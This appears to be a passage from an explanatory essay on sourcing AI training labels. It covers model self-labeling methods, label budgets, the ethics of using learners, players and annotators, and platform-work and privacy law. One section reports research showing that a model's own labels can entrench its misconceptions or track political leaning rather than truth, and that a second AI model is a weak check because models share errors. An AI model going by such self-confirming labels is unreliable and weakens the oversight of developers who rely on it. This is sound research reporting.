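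On Alpaca, a collection of paired chatbot answers, a model trained on these model-generated labels chose the better answer 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for one trained on people's labels. Each pair in the human training data had only one crowd worker's label, while a majority vote of four people set the correct test answers. The model-generated labels were therefore better training data than single crowd labels, but might not have beaten labels set by majority vote.

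The advantage was larger on a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five annotators identified the man's post about 60% of the time. The method reached 80%, about the same as training the model on correct labels. Human labels would have limited the model's accuracy because it already contained more information about the subject than the annotators had.

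Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial model, Claude 4 Sonnet. They had it label 5,000 comparisons before any training as an assistant, built a reward model from these labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant. A separate Anthropic reward model rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on math and code.

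A reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 labels from Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude's labels did better only when there were few human labels. A reward model trained on 5,000 Claude labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%.

The method cannot find a preference that the model cannot know. The researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. Its labels were no better than guesses. The same would apply to a particular community's taste or company's rules, so people still have to say what they want.

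### Can the model entrench its own misconceptions?

A set of false beliefs can also be coherent. Suppose a model had learned the common false belief that a thrown ball carries a fading upward force. Labels that applied this belief to balls, arrows and rockets would not contradict each other, and each would make the others easier to predict. The search could select these labels over the correct ones if they were easier for the model to predict.

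One result suggests this is not inevitable. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on its own labels scored 90.9%, compared with 92.0% when trained on correct labels. The gap was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model. However, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that the way the method groups TruthfulQA's answers can reveal some of the labels. If the grouping shows that several answers are either all true or all false, one obvious falsehood is enough for the model to label them all false.

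A more worrying result comes from Wen and colleagues, who found that the model's own labels gave much better results than a set with the same number of errors placed at random. They attribute this to the model's labels fitting its understanding of the task more closely. The wrong labels presumably fit that understanding too, so they would do little new damage to it but would also never correct it.

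Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing the method. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Without correct labels to check against, nobody would have known when to stop. Much simpler techniques came close to the published results, such as having the model label some items and then use those labels as examples for the next round. But when there were many more items to train on, training on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points, while most of the simple techniques gained nothing.

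In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) then designed harder tests. One used political statements that were true or false and also leaned left or right. When asked to label factual accuracy, almost every technique gave labels that matched political leaning better than truth. In another, the text mentioned that someone agreed with a randomly chosen solution out of two to a math problem, and most techniques lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. The techniques were also about as confident on questions of political values, which have no correct answer, as on arithmetic.

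These tests used a relative of Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute, mostly on a small model. They examined whether the model picked up the wrong feature of the text, not whether it held a false belief. The results still point to the same danger, because the labels followed whatever pattern stood out most to the model. Adding correct labels from an easier task helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where no one has the right answers to compare.

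A second AI model is a weak safeguard because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several models whether summaries were faithful to news articles. Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. No model matched the human labels on more than 74% of the summaries, so these two must both have differed from the human label on at least a fifth of them. If their errors were independent, both would have differed from it on less than a tenth. Some of those cases may be errors in the human labels, since the human raters often disagreed.

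### A worked budget

The following example uses invented prices and error rates to compare the options. A project has 1,000 yes-or-no items to label, and 200 of them concern a topic that most students misunderstand.

- A student's label costs $0.20 and is right 80% of the time on ordinary items but only 30% of the time on the misunderstood topic.
- An expert's label costs $10 and is right 95% of the time on every item.
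- A model's label costs almost nothing and is right 97% of the time on ordinary items and 60% of the time on the misunderstood topic.

| Plan | Cost | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 7 students vote on each item | $1,400 | 79.9% |
| 21 students vote on each item | $4,200 | 80.5% |
| 7 students vote, and an expert decides the 4–3 votes | $3,200 | 85.8% |
| 7 students vote, an expert checks 100 random items, then labels the whole misunderstood topic | $4,200 | 96.2% |
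| An expert labels every item | $10,000 | 95.0% |
| The model labels every item | about $0 | 89.6% |
| The model labels every item, with the same expert checks and relabeling | $2,800 | 96.4% |

The extra votes cost $2,800 and correct almost nothing, as in the earlier example of majority voting, which used the same student error rates. Sending close votes to an expert corrects more, but only a third of the votes on the misunderstood topic are close. On most of the rest, five or more students agree on the wrong answer, so the item never reaches the expert. About 133 of the 142 mistakes that remain under this plan are on that topic.

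The random check reveals the problem because it includes items on which the students agreed. About 20 of the 100 checked items would concern the misunderstood topic, and the expert would disagree with the students on about 17 of those and about six of the other 80. The expert then labels the 180 remaining items on the topic. This plan slightly outperforms having an expert label everything, because seven students together are right on 96.7% of the ordinary items.

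The plan works only if somebody can recognize which items belong to the topic. It also depends on the misconception being common. If only 10 of the 1,000 items were affected, 100 random checks would have a 35% chance of missing the misconception.

With these figures, the students add nothing, because the model labels ordinary items just as well for free. Suppose instead that the texts are in a language the model knows poorly, and it labels only 80% of the ordinary items correctly. After expert checks, 84.2% of the model's labels would be correct, while the students would still reach 96.2% with the same checks. Novices are therefore worth paying mainly when they know things the model doesn't.

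### What developers buy now

AI companies have been moving their spending toward specialists. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off about 500 people who labeled data for its chatbot Grok. It was cutting general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a reason for the wider shift. Chatbots trained on general ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was an exception because a computer can test whether code runs. To create a similar test for other fields, developers paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work. On one project, hundreds of people wrote sample questions, each with an ideal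 answer and a long checklist of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours.

A checklist can make an expert's time go further, since an AI grader can apply it to thousands of answers. In Ye and Benton's experiment, checklists helped with stories but, for research plans, did no better than the grader's original instructions.

Two explanations fit the shift, and they have different implications for novices. General annotators may have been too inaccurate for the work developers now need, such as judging a legal argument. Or they may have been accurate enough, but AI models could do the same work for less money, as in the example above. The Alpaca result supports the second explanation for everyday judgments about which answer is more helpful.

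Developers still buy some general judgments. One worker in the 凤凰网 article, a former content marketer, had a specialist project canceled and then rated chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the conversations seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing English.

None of these reports compares the accuracy of specialists with that of novices whose work was checked by experts. The layoffs show that xAI expected specialists to be better value despite their higher pay, but not how many of the general annotators' labels were wrong, or whether those annotators would have done better with the tools and instructions that Liu, Zeng and colleagues gave their own annotators.

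## When is collecting training data from learners and players exploitation?

A project can collect accurate labels from novices and still treat them unfairly. To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that this can happen even when both sides agree to a deal and gain from it. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert meets a seller who charges $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off paying, but most people would still say the seller exploited her.

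The philosopher Alan Wertheimer explained such cases by comparing the deal with a fair one instead of with no deal. On his account, a fair price is what something would fetch in a competitive market where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. With other sellers nearby, the hiker would have paid a few dollars. Similarly, a language learner may gain from labeling texts and still get less than she would if she knew what the labels were worth and could offer them to someone else.

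Nicholas Vrousalis instead treats exploitation as a way of profiting from power over another person, whether or not the price is fair. Suppose a teacher threatens to fail students who won't label data for her company, but pays them the market rate. The price passes Wertheimer's test, but for Vrousalis this is exploitation because the students work in response to her power and she gets richer from it. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, also focuses on the use of a person's vulnerability. He thinks people find this degrading even though it is not unjust by definition.

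The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that people often profit from someone else's need without doing anything wrong. A sandwich seller, for example, makes money from a customer's hunger, and nobody minds if the price is reasonable. Wertheimer's account is hard to apply here because nobody knows what a student's click would sell for in an ideal market.

### Four questions to ask of any scheme

These accounts disagree about what makes exploitation wrong, but they suggest the same practical questions:

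1. Do people know what their work is for? Someone who thinks she is only doing an exercise cannot judge whether the exchange is fair.
2. Can they refuse without losing anything important? If not, their agreement shows little about whether the terms are good.
3. What do they get? Money, lessons and enjoyment all count.
4. Who keeps the value? An exploiter has to benefit, so it matters whether the data enriches a company or is free for everyone to use.

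An uneven split of the gains does not prove exploitation. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the total gain from buying the water, yet she is the one being exploited. Similarly, a company can earn far more from a dataset than its contributors without wronging them. The case against the company is much stronger if the contributors also didn't know about the dataset or couldn't refuse.

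Benjamin Ferguson, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, argues that someone exploits another person only if they believe their gains wrong that person or are negligent in failing to see it. Developers therefore cannot escape blame simply by not asking whether they are wronging the learners and players whose data they collect.

### A cash contest and a paid experiment

The contest to label lung scans paid very little per answer. Duggan and colleagues report total prizes of $1,100 for 99,238 opinions, or about 1.1 cents each. No user won more than $25, so at least 44 people shared the money, and the average over all 426 users was $2.58.

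Experts using the same app gave 3.9 opinions a minute. At that speed, users would have earned about $2.60 an hour on average. They would have had to work nearly three times as fast to average the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

Yoo and colleagues treated their language learners more like employees. They used a small pilot study to set a payment for each session that would exceed South Korea's minimum wage of 9,160 won (about $7.04) an hour. They also paid learners 10,000 won for the hour spent on instructions and an orientation video. The table converts their figures to dollars at their exchange rate. The pay per label is an estimate based on the hourly rates and session times, and it includes pay for the short tests before and after labeling.

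| Who did the work | Pay per label | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Contest users, at the experts' speed | 1.1 cents | $2.60 |
| Language learners with a dictionary | 38 cents | $15.60 |
| Language learners with a machine translation | 38 cents | $17.50 |

The learners fared well on three of the four questions. They knew they were taking part in research, earned about twice the minimum wage, and improved their vocabulary. Most were willing to take part again. They also had little reason to feel pressured, since the researchers recruited them as paid participants rather than as pupils to grade.

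The contest is harder to judge. Its users knew that they were labeling medical data for prizes, and they could stop whenever they liked. They also got tutorials, feedback and presumably some fun. For someone who played on the bus instead of doing a crossword, $2.60 an hour is a bonus, but it would be a poor wage for someone who needed the money.

The project does not seem to have saved much by paying the crowd so little instead of hiring a single expert. At $100 an hour, the low end of the previous section's rates for specialized professionals, an expert working at the same speed could have labeled all 2,384 clips in about ten hours for roughly $1,000. That is close to the prize money, and the crowd was about as accurate as one expert. But doctors trained in ultrasound might charge much more, and finding ten free hours in their schedules may be harder than paying them.

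Paying so little also made it easy to waste people's time. At the experts' speed, the users' opinions would have taken about 420 hours to give, although far fewer would have produced nearly the same accuracy. Hourly pay would have been a good reason to stop collecting them sooner.

### Data from tests, games and coursework

Many people produce training data while trying to do something else. Luis von Ahn, who created the ESP Game, also helped create reCAPTCHA, a test in which web users typed two distorted words to prove they were human. One word was a check item whose answer was already known. Software had failed to read the other, which came from a scanned book or newspaper. Von Ahn and his colleagues reported in *Science* in 2008 that users had transcribed more than 440 million words in about a year. Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and later used it to read house numbers and label photographs.

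Most users probably didn't know they were transcribing books, and they couldn't refuse without giving up on the page. But each person lost only a few seconds and got a website with less spam. In 2016 a federal court in California dismissed a lawsuit by a Gmail user who argued that Google had made her work for free by having her type the second word.

If each word took five seconds to type, 440 million words would take about 600,000 hours. Nobody has a strong personal complaint about losing five seconds, so the objection is mainly that one organization keeps the benefit of so much unpaid work. The objection is weaker when the result is public, such as a newspaper archive that anyone can search, than when it is a private dataset.

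Location games raise a different problem, because players may agree to one use of their data and later learn of another. In November 2024 Niantic, then the owner of *Pokémon Go*, announced that it was building an AI model of physical places using scans that players had made with their phones. Niantic said that scanning was optional and that walking around while playing did not train the model. But someone who scanned a statue for an in-game reward several years earlier could hardly have known how the scan would be used.

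The same thing can happen to coursework. In early 2024 a company advertised a collection of student papers and recorded academic speech from the University of Michigan as training data for language models. The university said the company had acted without its approval, and that students had volunteered the material for research many years earlier. Their informed consent did not cover training language models. A project that wants to reuse old exercises can ask for consent again, or at least leave out the work of anyone it cannot reach.

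### The case for letting people contribute

The encyclopedia describes an argument philosophers call the non-worseness claim. Suppose a company has no duty to offer a free language course. If it offers one in exchange for translations, and learners gladly accept, everyone involved is better off than if the company had done nothing. It seems odd to blame the company more for this deal than for doing nothing.

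Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the claim. One reason is that Wertheimer compares a deal with no deal, a very low standard that the thirsty hiker's purchase easily meets. The claim also applies only when people really consent and nobody else suffers. Still, it is a useful reminder that banning a poor deal can leave people with nothing. If Duolingo had been forbidden to let learners translate news articles, some might have lost free lessons they valued.

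The strength of this defense depends on whether the labeling teaches anything. In Yoo and colleagues' experiment, beginners learned the most vocabulary but were the least accurate annotators. A company that wants good labels therefore has a reason to keep giving people work after they have stopped learning much from it. It could fairly count labeling as a lesson at first, then pay for it once the learner has mastered the material.

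Enjoyment and public benefit also count as returns. People spend thousands of hours editing Wikipedia without feeling exploited, because they know what they are contributing to and can read the result for free. Players who helped label pictures for blind web users may have felt the same. However, a public benefit does not by itself justify keeping the purpose secret. If the cause is good, many people will help after hearing about it, and the others have a right to refuse.

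### When refusing is hard

Students are in a weaker position than players because a teacher controls their grades. Turnitin, a service that checks essays for plagiarism, keeps copies to compare with later ones. Four American high school students sued its owner because their schools required them to submit essays through the service or receive a zero. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that the company's use of the essays was fair use under copyright law. The ruling did not settle whether the schools had treated the students fairly, and it concerned plagiarism checks, not AI training.

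A labeling exercise can be a good assignment. Students may learn a lot from classifying their classmates' comments or explaining faulty programs, and a teacher may reasonably require such work. Reusing the answers to train a model is a separate matter, because it adds nothing to the lesson. On Vrousalis's account, reuse becomes exploitation when someone uses the power to grade for their own gain. A teacher can avoid much of this problem by grading the exercise as usual and asking permission to reuse the answers only after grades are final, preferably through someone else, so that students lose nothing by refusing.

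Internships can put much more pressure on students. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that vocational schools in China were sending students to label data for AI companies in internships they needed to graduate. The work was repetitive and poorly paid. A student who refuses may lose a diploma, and the school may have its own interest in supplying workers. Such a scheme does badly on the second and third questions, even if every student has signed a contract. The reporting does not show how common the practice is.

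Age checks can also fail. In 2023, a *Wired* investigation described teenagers who had worked on annotation platforms that officially accepted only adults, including a young man in Pakistan who had started at 15 using a relative's details. The platforms were apparently unaware of their ages. For a teenager in a poor household, even a few dollars a day can be hard to turn down, so Wertheimer's condition about desperate situations matters as much as the age rule. Closing a teenager's account protects them from unsuitable content but removes the income.

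### What annotators report about pay and time

Paid annotators can refuse a task more easily than students can, but they may depend on the work. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a 2025 study in which a union of technology workers and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median workweek was 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about paying their bills.

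Unpaid time lowers the real wage. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. A worker with 29 paid hours a week really earns $13.59 an hour if they also work three unpaid hours, and $11.76 if they work eight. Workers in the study also complained about unpaid training.

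More than half of respondents whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

The sample is small for such a varied workforce, and a union is more likely to reach workers who have complaints. So the percentages are better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

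Hara and colleagues (2018) avoided this weakness by recording what 2,676 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did across 3.8 million tasks. They estimated a median wage of about $2 an hour, counting time spent looking for tasks and on work that earned nothing. Only 4% of the workers earned more than $7.25 an hour. These figures are old and cover all kinds of tasks, but they suggest that the low hourly return in the ultrasound contest was not unusual for online piecework.

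### Do poor conditions produce poor data?

The union and TechEquity argue that workers' lack of control over their work lowers its quality and makes AI systems riskier. If they are right, developers have a selfish reason to treat annotators well. But the study's evidence is mostly the workers' own view, since the survey did not compare their labels with reference labels.

Low pay alone does not reliably ruin labels. Snow and colleagues got useful emotion ratings from Mechanical Turk for about 0.03 cents each. In a 2009 study, Mason and Watts varied the pay for tasks such as putting traffic photographs in order. Workers who earned more did more tasks, but no more accurately. The people in these experiments chose short, simple tasks, so the results may not apply to someone who labels difficult material all week.

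The evidence about time, training and tools is stronger. In the tests behind Skywork-Reward-V2, better guidelines and tools made the same annotators' labels much more useful. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment had ten minutes per program and relied on a few simple tests. An annotator with a strict time limit has to take similar shortcuts.

Treating annotators fairly can improve the data, but neither fair treatment nor good data guarantees the other. Hurried people tend to take the same shortcuts, so a majority vote will not remove the resulting mistakes. A developer who cares only about data quality therefore has good reason to give annotators enough time and training, but much less reason to pay for waiting time or health insurance. Only 23% of the surveyed workers got health insurance from their employer.

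### Labor law for platform workers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who do paid work through digital platforms, from delivering food to labeling data. It presumes they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them. These rules could matter a great deal to annotators whose accounts software closes after they fail a few check items.

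The 27 member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. Several others already had some of the required rules. A directive binds governments first, so an annotator in a late country generally can't use it directly against a private company. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a different directive.

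A global treaty followed in 2026. On June 12 the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, as Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) includes online work and work through subcontractors, which is how many annotators find their jobs. It requires countries to ensure that:

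- workers get clear information about their pay and any deductions;
- platforms tell workers before they start about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them;
- workers can ask for a written explanation of important automated decisions that harm them, and for a review if a platform withholds pay or closes an account.

The treaty guarantees a minimum wage to employees but requires governments only to consider one for other workers. It doesn't directly address pay for waiting time, though OnLabor's *Making Gig Work Pay* argues that older ILO conventions on working hours already support such pay. Countries may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if including them would cause serious problems.

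The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force a year after the first two ratify. It therefore cannot take effect before June 2027.

Both laws cover only paid work, so they exclude most learners and players, such as a student who labels data for course credit or a web user who types a word to open a page. A contest with cash prizes is a borderline case, and courts may have to decide whether a chance of winning $25 counts as payment for work.

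### Rules on students' and children's data

People who work without pay must rely mainly on privacy law. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act generally requires consent before a school releases a student's records. However, a school may share records with a contractor that performs a service for it under its control, and the law does not cover records from which the school has properly removed everything that identifies a student. A company could therefore train a model on anonymous coursework without asking for consent.

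Students' judgments of one another's work have even less protection. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that the marks students give classmates' papers are not education records, at least until the teacher collects and records them.

Children under 13 have stronger rights online. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites and apps aimed at them to get a parent's consent before collecting their personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, updated its rules in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. The FTC said that passing a child's information to another company to train AI is not an essential part of a service, so a company that makes a children's game needs a parent's separate consent to do this and can't just include it in the game's general terms.

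Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, consent is valid only if people give it freely, and its preamble warns against relying on consent where one side has much more power. A student's consent to a teacher or a public school is therefore doubtful. If an online service relies on consent, a child must be at least 16 to give it alone, though countries may lower the age to 13. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, and a company may claim a legitimate interest instead.

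These laws protect information about identifiable people, and a label often contains none. Once a company has removed the names, a student's preference for one translation over another reveals almost nothing about the student, but it is still useful for training. Privacy law can therefore protect a student's identity without requiring the company to explain what the exercise is for, offer an alternative or share what it earns.
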